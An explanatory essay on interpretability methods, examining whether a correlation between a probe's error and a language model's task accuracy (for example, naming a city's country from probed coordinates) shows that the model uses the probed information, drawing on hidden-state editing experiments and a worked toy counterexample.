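# Can a correlation between a probe's error and task accuracy show that a language model uses the probed information?

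## What a probe measures and what it means for a model to use it

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries about its input. Researchers run text through a trained language model, save the vectors of numbers it computes, and train a much smaller predictor, called a probe, to recover some property of the text from those vectors. The property may be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the position of a city on the globe. A probe with a small error shows that the vectors carry the property in some form. Most people who build probes also want to know whether the model uses the property when it produces an answer. Some have tried to answer this with a correlation in which the share of right answers rises as the probe's error falls.

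### A city, its longitude and its country

Given the prompt "Tokyo is located in the country of", a language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, called the token's hidden state, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains that each layer computes an update and adds it to the existing vector, so the hidden state at any depth equals the starting vector plus all the updates so far. Some updates draw on other tokens, which is how information about Tokyo can reach the word "of", where the model has to produce a country. After the last layer comes the output head, which *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes as the final linear layer that maps a hidden state to next-token logits. A logit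 is a raw score for one token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If "Japan" has the highest logit, the model answers "Japan".

A probe branches off this computation partway. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 family of models, saved the hidden state on the last token of each name at every layer, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. For longitude, a linear probe is a weighted sum:

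predicted longitude = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length (4,096 for the smallest of these models, 8,192 for the largest) and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that minimize the squared differences between predicted and true longitudes over a training set of places, plus a penalty on large weights. The model's own weights stay frozen.

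Tokyo lies at about 139.7 degrees east, so a probe that puts it at 131 is off by 8.7 degrees. Probing loss, or probe error, averages such errors over many cities, often after squaring them. It is most informative when measured on cities left out of the probe's training set. On such held-out places, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe explained about 91 percent of the variance in the coordinates, using hidden states from 60 percent of the way through the largest model. A more flexible, nonlinear probe explained about 93 percent. By ordinary standards, the coordinates are decodable, meaning that a probe can recover them.

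Downstream accuracy is the share of correct answers on a task that seems to need the property, in this case naming the country. The answers may come from the model itself, as its next word after the prompt, or from a separate classifier that researchers train on the model's hidden states to pick the country. A result from the classifier is only indirect evidence about the model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that training on next-word prediction aims at probable continuations and not at true ones, so an atlas may be the wrong standard even for the model's own answers. The probable answer and the true one will seldom differ for capital cities, but they might for obscure towns.

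### Three claims and one inference

Someone who has fitted a good longitude probe may make any of three claims about the model, each needing more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that longitude is decodable. It concerns only the saved vectors and what correlates with them, not what the model does afterwards.

A stronger claim is that the probe's direction affects the model's output. To test this, a researcher can move Tokyo's hidden state in the direction given by the weights *w*, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the logits of the countries change. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) intervened on category membership, using directions estimated from the model. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted a direction for "part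 of France" from the hidden state of "Paris", added one for "part of Germany", and counted the edit as a success if Germany became more probable than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded 56 percent of the time on average over five domains, from locations to research topics. Random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14 percent of the time, so the size of the change cannot explain the result. In Qwen3 14B, however, the method identified the right parent category for organisms 80 percent of the time, but edits along the same directions changed the answer as intended in only 12 percent of cases.

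The strongest claim is that the model's ordinary computation, without any intervention, uses a city's longitude to determine its country. This is what reliance, or use, means. It can be tested, because changing the longitude alone would then change the answer in the way the task predicts. For example, a point a little over six degrees east of Paris, at the same latitude, is near Pforzheim in Germany. If a model finds countries by position, shifting the longitude of Paris by that amount should make it more likely to answer Germany. If it has simply stored the pair "Paris, France", its answer should not change, however well a probe can read the longitude of Paris from its hidden states.

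Reliance in this sense depends on the task. The same model might use longitude when a user asks which of two cities lies further east, but not use it when the user asks for a country. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also makes the criteria for when part of a model represents a property depend on the task. One criterion is that the model uses the information to perform that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes the notion less general and so less explanatory. That may be a fair complaint about the word "representation", but it has little force against a question about one task, since an argument from country accuracy can only support a conclusion about naming countries.

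A successful edit is some evidence that a model relies on the probed information, but it is not proof. Barez and colleagues warn that an edit may alter several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway. For example, pushing a hidden state along a longitude direction may change more than longitude. In *Before the Choice*, which examines whether models represent options they do not choose, Sion (2026) similarly separates content, computation and causal guidance, and insists that evidence for one does not establish the next.

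The inference under examination tries to reach reliance by a shorter route:

1. A probe reads property Z from a model's hidden states.
2. Over some range of conditions, probe error and task accuracy move in opposite directions: where the error is lower, the accuracy is higher.
3. Therefore the model relies on Z to do the task.

The conditions may be successive edits to the hidden states, different models, or checkpoints saved during one model's training. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) made the argument most directly in *More than Correlation*. They took a negative correlation between a probe's error on city coordinates and the model's accuracy at predicting the country as evidence that the coordinates help to predict the country.

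Steps 1 and 2 are measurements that anyone with the model can repeat. Inferring step 3 from them requires assuming that whatever lowered the probe's error changed nothing else that the accuracy depends on. Suppose some change to a hidden state makes both the city's longitude and its country easier to read off. The correlation in step 2 will then appear whether or not the model uses longitude to produce the answer.

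### Why an accurate probe leaves the matter open

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the probed information. Even if a probe can recover 91 percent of the variance in the coordinates from the hidden states, the model may not have encoded that information for a reason.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes the information that a probe finds from the information that the model uses, and a probing score measures only what the probe finds. The model and the probe are trained separately. The model first learns to map an input to an output, and the probe then learns to map the model's saved hidden states to the property, without reference to the model's original task. A researcher could delete every layer above the one under study, leaving the model unable to answer anything, and the probe's score would not change. The score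 therefore cannot show what information the upper layers use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point in philosophical terms, saying that probing rests on information, which is a correlation with the state of the world, and not on use, which is a role in what the system does next.

A hidden state can also carry information that no later layer reads. Each layer adds to the vector, so what an early layer wrote can remain after it is no longer needed, and Barez and colleagues mention this as one way a property can be decodable but unused. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap on trials where a model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer's hidden states still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate. This shows how far a probe's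 output and the model's can diverge on the same hidden state. It does not show that the correct value is unused in general, because the model may well use it on trials it gets right.

A probe may also supply some of the knowledge itself, which matters a good deal for the city example. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility against their own result. Suppose a model stores no coordinates, only a separate direction for membership in each country. A probe can give the direction for Japan a weight of 138, the one for France a weight of 2 and the one for Argentina a weight of minus 65, and add them up. It will then place every Japanese city at 138 degrees east, near the middle of the country, and its error over the whole globe will be small. The longitudes are in the probe's weights, which were fitted to the true longitudes in the training set, while the model represents only which country each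 city is in. Pushing a hidden state along this probe's direction would strengthen some country directions and weaken others, so it could change the model's answer even though the model never computed a longitude.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then checked where the probes put that country's places. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is clearly worse but still far better than guessing. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right position relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of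 its own, which seems right, and they concede that a hierarchy of membership features, with regions above countries, could produce the same pattern. The test concerns what the model stores, and leaves open whether the model uses the stored position when asked for a country.

### Control tasks

Researchers have long worried that a probe learns the task itself, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose the best-known remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They point out that as long as the hidden states preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect the probe's capacity more than anything about the model.

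Their example was tagging English words with one of 45 parts of speech, from the hidden states of an earlier language model called ELMo. Alongside the real task they built a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave each occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence. There is no grammar in such labels. A probe can succeed on them only by identifying the word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

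| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the control task shows that the nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorization. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate at tagging with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2 against 96.6), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to decode from that layer.

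*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks look nothing like language, since a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, and that the best solution to them is pure memorisation. Belinkov notes that the design suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to other properties. Researchers have since adapted it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because position was the shortcut its probes might exploit. A version for cities could draw a random longitude for each country and give it to all the cities there. If a probe predicted these random longitudes for new cities as well as it predicts the real ones, it would probably be looking up the country.

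The result of a control task would be worth knowing, but it would not show whether the model uses the probed information. A control task compares two sets of labels on the same saved hidden states, without involving the model's answer. A longitude probe could therefore be perfectly selective even if the model names countries without using longitude.

Evidence about whether a model uses a property must include the model's behaviour. Researchers can edit the hidden states to change the property and measure how the logits and answers change, provided they compare the results with those of equal-sized edits that do not target the property. They can test whether probe error and task accuracy are correlated across models and training checkpoints, and whether the model makes errors on the same cities as the probe and in the same direction. They can erase the property and measure how much worse the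 model performs. Belinkov reports that this loss is sometimes small even when the probe was accurate. Researchers can also build tasks for which they know in advance what information the model needs.

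## Editing hidden states to lower a probe's error: the city-location experiment

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that a linear probe can recover coordinates, but warned that this does not show that the model uses them. They also ran a few small interventions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they found one neuron, a single unit inside a layer, whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held it at different values and had the model complete a sentence ending "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. For places, they only set neurons to zero. Zeroing one "space neuron" hurt the model's predictions most in passages about climate, and zeroing another hurt them most where the next word was often "Europe". So some geographical information in the model affects its output, though none of these tests involved naming a city's country.

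In December 2023, Chen and colleagues set out to answer critics who still dismissed the coordinates as a statistical correlation. They edited the hidden states of city names to lower or raise a probe's error in reading the coordinates, then measured how accurately the model named each city's country.

### Cities, probes and two kinds of error

Chen and colleagues used two models much smaller than the largest Llama-2. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, continues a text word by word. DeBERTa-v2, with 1.5 billion, comes from a family of models that researchers mainly use to turn text into vectors for other tasks. The cities came from a public dataset, limited to the 100 countries with the most entries. Because many cities share a name, each name included its administrative district, as in "London, Ontario".

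To collect hidden states, they put each city into the prompt "The latitude and longitude of <name of the city> is" and averaged the vectors of all the tokens at each layer. They hoped this wording would draw out only the city's location, since its name can also suggest its population or wealth. A prompt cannot guarantee that, and the country is especially hard to exclude from a vector that encodes a city's location.

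They then trained probes to predict latitude and longitude, using two measures of error. One was the usual squared difference in degrees. It treats the globe as a flat sheet, so if a city lies at 179 degrees east and the probe puts it at 179 degrees west, the error counts as 358 degrees, although the two points are only 2 degrees apart. It also gives a degree of longitude the same weight everywhere, whereas a degree near the poles spans far fewer kilometres than one at the equator. Their alternative, GeoDist, is the distance over the surface of a sphere of radius *r*:

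distance = 2*r* · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the true and predicted latitudes, Δφ is the difference between them, and Δλ is the difference in longitude.

By either measure, the probe's error fell until about the 12th layer and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did clearly better than linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found little difference in their larger models. In a cruder comparison, distances between countries in the hidden states had an average rank correlation of only about 0.2 with distances on the globe, which Chen and colleagues did not consider conclusive.

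### The edit

Given a trained probe *f*, one can compute the gradient of the probing loss for any city. This is a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the error fastest. A step the opposite way lowers the error:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ − ∂*L*(*f*(*h*ₜ), *y*) / ∂*h*ₜ

In this rule, *h*ₜ is the hidden state after *t* steps, *y* gives the city's true coordinates, and *L* is either of the two measures of error. Repeating the step, called gradient descent, moves the probe's reading toward *y*. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent, which moves the reading away from *y*. The weights of the probe and the model stay fixed.

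Suppose the probe predicts Tokyo's longitude as 131 degrees east. Gradient descent changes the hidden state until the probe predicts a value near 139.7, the longitude in the researchers' dataset. If the model had the wrong location for Tokyo, or none, the edit adds the correct one from the dataset. It also adds any other information encoded along the same directions, which may include the country.

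### A classifier trained to name the country

For their first test, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last-layer hidden states. They reasoned that if predicting the country uses latitude and longitude, correcting the coordinates should improve the prediction. On GPT-Neo's hidden states, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily with the number of descent steps, fell under ascent, and did not change with random noise. They initially based their argument on this negative correlation between the probe's error and the classifier's accuracy.

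They also measured how much the edit changed the classifier's logit for the true country. The mean change was 0.122. A Z-test of whether this mean differs from zero gave a p-value of 4.43 × 10⁻³³, but the test can't identify the cause of the change. If the other countries' logits stay the same, a rise of 0.122 increases the classifier's odds for the true country by about 13 percent.

GeoDist did somewhat better than squared error. Editing with it raised the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy by an extra 0.025, and the GPT-Neo classifier reached a similar gain with smaller edits. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models know the real geometry of the earth as well as the numerical values of coordinates. Their maps suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the GeoDist probe separates countries more cleanly. Under squared error, the probe's predictions for GPT-Neo mixed Chinese and Japanese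 cities together, while under GeoDist each country's cities clustered within its own territory. Cleaner separation will also push hidden states more directly toward the right country, whether or not the model represents the earth as a sphere.

In another edit, they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires as its target and expected the classifier to switch to Argentina. The logits for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. This pattern is geographical, but one would also expect it if the probe merely added up country directions, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark had raised. An edit can lower such a probe's longitude reading only by weakening the directions for Asian countries and strengthening those for countries in the Americas.

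The country predictions come from the classifier rather than from GPT-Neo, and the classifier may use information that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues also define the logit change with a formula that applies the classifier directly to the edited hidden state. If the formula is meant literally, no layer of the model processes the edited state before the classifier does, and the test only compares two predictors that the researchers trained on the model's vectors. The formula may be shorthand, though, because elsewhere they describe editing an intermediate layer and reading the last one.

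### GPT-Neo's own next word

Only the second test concerns the model's own output. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the name of a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and counted the answer as correct if the next token was the first token of the country's name. They edited the hidden state of the last token of the city's name at layer 12, let the remaining layers run, and compared the predictions. After 80 steps the changes were as follows:

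| Measure | Descent (probe error lowered) | Ascent (probe error raised) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Right country among the top five tokens | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Mean logit of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Descent thus produced fewer than two additional correct answers per thousand cities. A hundred repetitions with different random seeds gave a mean gain of 0.0019, again with a p-value close to zero. Ascent reduced both kinds of accuracy to almost zero. With the other logits held fixed, descent raised the odds of the correct country by about 1 percent, and ascent divided them by about ten thousand.

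Chen and colleagues conjecture that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could add little, while ascent removed information it needed. The results fit this conjecture badly. Accuracy fell by 0.4959 to nearly zero, so GPT-Neo must have been wrong about roughly half of the cities before any edit, and correcting their coordinates fixed hardly any of those errors. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with geography. For example, the model might have written "the" where the expected token was "United". But for about three cities in ten, the right country was not among the five most likely tokens, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

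The small gain could have other explanations. Chen and colleagues describe no new probe for this test, and a probe fitted to averages over one prompt may give poor directions for editing a single token in another. If so, the small gain would not show whether GPT-Neo uses the coordinates. GPT-Neo may also have already retrieved the country by layer 12, too early for the coordinates at that layer to matter. That would be evidence against the model using them, at least from that layer on.

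The collapse under ascent is also hard to interpret. A model that uses the coordinates would fail when they are badly wrong, but a model that does not use them could also fail once its hidden state is far outside the normal range. Chen and colleagues report no random-noise comparison for this test, and they do not say what the model output instead of the right countries. It would be strong evidence of use if GPT-Neo had named the country at each city's new probed location, while commas and stray words would suggest damage.

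Their conclusion goes well beyond these results. They write that language models learn "an internal world model of space that governs their behavior", and that this is more than memorizing the training data. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* treats the experiment as a step in the right direction but objects that it manipulated only one structure. The names of cities and countries also form a pattern in text through how often they occur together, and hidden states may match that pattern as well as they match the map. The paper proposes tightening or loosening each match separately to see which affects performance more. This requires cases where the two structures differ. If the task is naming capitals, for instance, Australia probably occurs more often with Sydney than with its actual capital.

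### Edits toward the truth and edits toward a chosen false value

Chen and colleagues took their method from earlier work on grammar. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The network had to prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject, even with other nouns in between. They trained probes to read from the network's internal state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In the sentences the network got wrong, this information was already faulty at the subject, well before the verb. So they paused the network just after the subject, used the probe's gradient to shift the network's state slightly toward the correct choice of singular or plural, and let it read on.

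Given the fragment "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited network slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". After the edit it preferred "suggests", mainly because "suggest" had become less likely. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the 41 original test sentences (from 32 correct to 35) and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on 369 nonsense variants with the same grammar (from 261 to 279). Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes pick up features that the network uses.

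The case is stronger in some ways than the one for city coordinates. The edit was small, it addressed a fault that the probes had already located, and it changed the network's own output several words later. But the verb's number is also the answer to the task. Writing in the correct number shows that the network can use the answer in that form, but it is less clear that the network would have found the answer that way without the edit.

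Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, also used a probe's gradient to edit hidden states, but toward a false target. They trained an eight-layer network on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which a legal move must trap opposing discs between two of the player's own. The transcripts listed only moves, but a nonlinear probe could still read the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent.

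Li and colleagues then chose one square, changed its state to make a false board, and adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the probe's output matched that board. They repeated the edit at each layer up to the last, because later layers also use information that the first edit hasn't changed, so editing a single layer was unlikely to be enough. Changing a square usually changes which moves are legal. If *N* moves were legal on the false board, they took the network's *N* most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Scored against the false board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

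A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have memorized which moves go with them. The edit reduced the errors on these cases from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain unless later layers compute legal moves from something very similar to the board that the probe reads.

Editing a hidden state toward a specific false location is more informative than editing it toward the true one or just increasing the probe's error, because researchers can work out in advance which wrong answer the model should give. If they edit the hidden state for Tokyo toward a location in Argentina, the model should answer Argentina, and with 100 countries in the dataset, damage alone would be unlikely to produce that answer. An edit toward the true location should raise accuracy, but so could changes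 other than better coordinates, such as a stronger trace of the city's identity or country. Accuracy also can't improve on cities that the model already gets right. Ascent on the probe's error should lower accuracy, but almost any damage would do the same.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written words. The experiment replaced a hidden state from one problem with the corresponding state from another. At one early position, the swap changed the original answer in 91.0 percent of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 71.5 percent. Counting every changed answer would have overstated how often the swap produced the other problem's answer by 19.5 percentage points.

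Editing a hidden state toward a false location gives ambiguous evidence if the edit also changes other properties. Buenos Aires has both a longitude and a country, so any edit that makes Tokyo's hidden state more like an Argentine city's will favour the answer Argentina, even if the model ignores longitude. A better test would shift two cities by the same number of degrees, with only one shift crossing into another country. Moving Warsaw twenty degrees west would put it in eastern England, while moving Moscow twenty degrees east would keep it in Russia. If GPT-Neo uses position to determine the country, the first shift should change its answer and the second should not.

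*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, applies similar logic to the country, continent and language of cities. Editing a city's continent should change the model's answers about its continent but not about its language. *MIB* reports that methods can generally separate the three attributes. A model may therefore store a city's country directly rather than derive it from the city's position.

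### Interventions on location and world state since 2025

More recent experiments have mostly followed the Othello design and specified a false state in advance, with mixed results for general language models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and added a direction for a chosen spatial relation to the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Tehenan and colleagues took the outputs as evidence that the model uses these directions in its predictions. But they scored success by matching words, so a direction that simply makes the word "above" more likely could count as a success without changing where the model represents any object.

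*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) replaced a model's hidden states with those from a different spatial situation. The model's answers shifted toward the trajectory that fits that situation, most strongly when the replacement was in layers 14 to 18. This is better evidence than a loss of accuracy, because the answers moved in the predicted direction. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) uses prompts that give a distance from a named place, which is closer to real geography. Its preliminary results show strong effects in the first layers that seem to come from the number, and weaker, more scattered effects from the words "miles from".

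*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on geometric constraints, which probes could read from the hidden states. When an object's input was corrupted, restoring its hidden states often restored the probe's prediction. The experimenters also tried to steer the models from "under-constrained" toward "well-constrained" along the difference between the average hidden states for the two classes. No answer changed to the target in any model, at any layer or strength. This shows that successfully editing a probe's prediction guarantees little about the model's answer. It does not prove that the models ignore the property, because a different direction might have worked.

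Small networks trained on a single task give cleaner results. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained one on solutions to Sudoku puzzles, where each digit may appear only once in any row, column or box. They took the digit that the network was about to place and edited the hidden state to encode that this digit was already present in the cell's row, column and box. At the most sensitive layer, the logit of the planned move fell by about 25, and the network chose a different move in over 99 percent of cases. The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choice changed in at least 95 percent of cases at every layer, including early ones where, by Kniazev and Fijalkow's account, the representation had not yet formed. At the third and fourth layers, however, about three quarters of the new choices were still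 valid moves, which one would not expect if the edit had merely disrupted the network.

The experiment closest to the city question used a network that predicts taxi routes through Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the hidden states recorded there and subtracting the overall average. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted its direction from the hidden state and added the other's. In 93.0 percent of 200 scenes, the network made the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without an edit, and it did so in 8.0 percent of scenes when the edit used directions for random intersections.

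Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", a plane in the hidden states that encodes the bearing of the destination. When they set this plane to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. So the network uses both the taxi's position and a direction in space.

A linear probe predicted latitude and longitude from the intersection directions, explaining 98.8 percent of the variance on intersections left out of its training, compared with about half in an untrained network. However, Beckmann and colleagues state that they have not shown that the network uses this spatial layout. The teleportation edits do not show this either, because they replace one intersection's whole direction with another's, and the network may represent each intersection individually, by its legal moves and the streets that lead out of it.

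## Why probe error and accuracy can move together when the property is not used

In the city-location experiment, edits that lowered a probe's error also raised accuracy, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the coordinates help predict the country. For a linear probe, simple algebra gives the effect of such an edit on any answer's logit. The correct country's logit can rise even if the model never uses longitude to find the country.

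### What one step does to a logit

A linear probe for latitude and longitude computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* has one row of weights for each coordinate. Its residual is the predicted location minus the true one:

*e* = *Wh* + *b* − *y*

If the loss is the squared error |*e*|², its gradient with respect to the hidden state is 2*W*ᵀ*e*. A descent step of size η therefore changes the hidden state by

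Δ*h* = −2η *W*ᵀ*e*

For example, if the probe places Tokyo 8.7 degrees too far west, the step adds a multiple of the longitude weights to Tokyo's hidden state.

Now let *g* be the gradient of one answer's logit with respect to the same hidden state, with the later layers running as usual. For a small step, the logit changes by about

*g* · Δ*h* = −2η (*Wg*) · *e*

The vector *Wg* has one entry for latitude and one for longitude, which give how much the probe's readings would change if the hidden state moved along *g*. Suppose that moving the hidden state toward "Japan" also moves the probe's reading east, and that the probe has placed a Japanese city too far west. Then the longitude entry of *Wg* is positive, the longitude entry of *e* is negative, and the step raises the logit for Japan.

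A least-squares probe with a constant term has an average residual of zero on the cities used to fit it. To first order, the average logit change over those cities is therefore non-zero whenever *Wg* and *e* are correlated across them.

Least-squares regression makes a correlation between probe error and task accuracy likely. Its predictions are less spread out than the true values, so the probe tends to place eastern cities too far west and western cities too far east. Correcting these errors therefore moves eastern cities east and western cities west on average. If whatever raises an eastern country's logit also moves the probe's prediction east, the correct country's logit will tend to rise, even if no later layer computes a longitude.

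A non-zero logit change shows that the probe's directions affect the output, but not which of the properties encoded along them is responsible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "behavioral null-space" for the changes to a hidden state that leave the output unchanged. If all the probe's weights lay in that space, *Wg* would be zero and no logit would change.

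*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) has the same gap in its definition of use. Under this definition, a model uses syntax if its output has a non-zero gradient with respect to the part of the hidden state that encodes syntax. This works in the paper's illustration, where that part encodes nothing else. But if a direction encoded both longitude and country, the model would count as using longitude even if only the country affected its output.

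### A model that ignores position within the country

A toy example has two countries, with the border at longitude zero. A city's country *c* is +1 or −1, and its longitude is *z* = *c* + *w*, where *w* is its position within the country, between −1 and 1. The hidden state contains two numbers, *u* = *c* + noise and *v* = *w*. The model uses only the sign of *u* to answer, while the probe estimates longitude as *u* + *v*.

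Take a city with *c* = 1, *w* = 0.5 and noise of −1.2. Its true longitude is 1.5, and one descent step with η = 0.1 has the following effect:

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (*u*, *v*) | (−0.2, 0.5) | (0.04, 0.74) |
| Probe's reading | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Probing loss | 1.44 | 0.518 |
| Model's answer | −1 (wrong) | +1 (right) |

The probing loss falls by almost two thirds and a wrong answer becomes right, although the model ignores position within the country.

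For every city, the probe's residual equals the noise in *u*, because *u* + *v* − *z* leaves only that noise. The noise also causes all the model's mistakes. Repeated descent steps remove half of it from *u*. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises from 84 to 98 percent as the loss goes to zero. Ascent amplifies the noise, and accuracy falls toward the 50 percent expected from guessing. A graph of accuracy against loss would show a clear negative correlation.

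With this much noise, least squares would give *u* half the weight of *v*, rather than the equal weights in *u* + *v*. Following that probe's gradient to the end still raises accuracy from 84 to 93 percent and the average score of the right country (*u* for one country, −*u* for the other) from 1 to 1.2.

A model that uses *u* does use location in a sense, because a country is a coarse location and *u* indicates which half of the toy world the city is in. But then the finding shows only that the model uses a representation of the country to name the country. The claim that the model uses longitude is stronger, because it implies that the answer should change when the longitude crosses a border.

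Editing *v* alone tests whether the model uses longitude. A city just inside the border might have *u* = 1 and *v* = −0.9, so its longitude is 0.1. Lowering *v* to −1.1 moves the longitude to −0.1, in the other country. A model that uses longitude would change its answer, but this one does not, because *u* is still 1. Conversely, subtracting 2 from *u* and adding 2 to *v* leaves the probe's reading unchanged but flips the model's answer.

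In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions correspond to *v*. One way to look for them would be to train a probe to predict each city's longitude minus its country's average, then remove from the probe's weights whatever helps predict the country.

### The edit contains information about the answer

Because the update rule includes *y*, each step adds information about the city's true location to the hidden state, and a city's coordinates determine its country.

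In an extreme case, a model gives every city the same hidden state, so the best probe can only predict the average location for every city. A descent step then adds to each hidden state a scaled copy of that city's true displacement from the average. A later layer or classifier that responds to those directions can distinguish cities in Japan from cities in Argentina, even though the model's original hidden states were identical.

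Tucker and colleagues made the same kind of edit to a question-answering version of BERT, an earlier language model. They edited its hidden states toward the correct grammatical structure, and its answers generally improved. But one of their 288 prompts mentioned some keys "by the cabinet which was green" and then asked what was green, and a structure that attaches "which was green" to "the cabinet" nearly gives the answer.

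Their tests on ambiguous sentences avoid this problem because there is no single right answer for an edit to supply. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", either "was" or "were" can fill the gap, depending on how one groups the words. They edited the model's representations toward each structure in turn and checked whether the model's preference shifted as that structure predicts. It often did, most clearly with a new type of probe that they designed.

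Two controls could show how much of the gain in country accuracy comes from this kind of help. The first would edit each city toward the coordinates of another city in the same country. If accuracy rises just as much, the city's own position is not responsible. A stricter control would train a probe on the control task for cities, in which each country has a random longitude, and edit each city toward its country's number, which identifies the country but contains no geography. If this worked as well as the real coordinates, the original result would be no evidence that the model uses a map.

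### Correlated properties share directions

In the toy example, the probe read *u* because the country helps to predict longitude. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely on a correlated property even when it could classify the training examples without it. They assumed ideal conditions, in which separate coordinates hold the two properties and the target property's coordinates are enough to classify every training example correctly. They considered a linear probe trained to maximize its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the other property's coordinates can separate those nearest examples, giving these coordinates a little weight widens the margin, so the trained probe uses them.

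Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden state that has one coordinate for profession and one for gender. The gender probe learns a direction that mixes the two, so any edit along it changes both. Their proof covers properties with two values, but regression has the same problem whenever the property's own signal in the hidden state is noisy or incomplete.

A probe can put weight on parts of the hidden state that carry no information about the property. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the longitude plus a disturbance *n*, and another is *n* alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so using it to edit the longitude changes both numbers. The disturbance might reflect how common the city's name is, which could well affect the model's answer. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same effect in neuroscience,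 where linear decoders cancel correlated noise by giving weight to sources with no relevant signal.

A probe can also learn a correlate of the property instead of the property itself. *Representation in large language models* discusses probes trained to detect whether statements are true. They did badly on negated statements, apparently because they had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training data. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the high dimension of hidden states increases the risk of spurious correlations.

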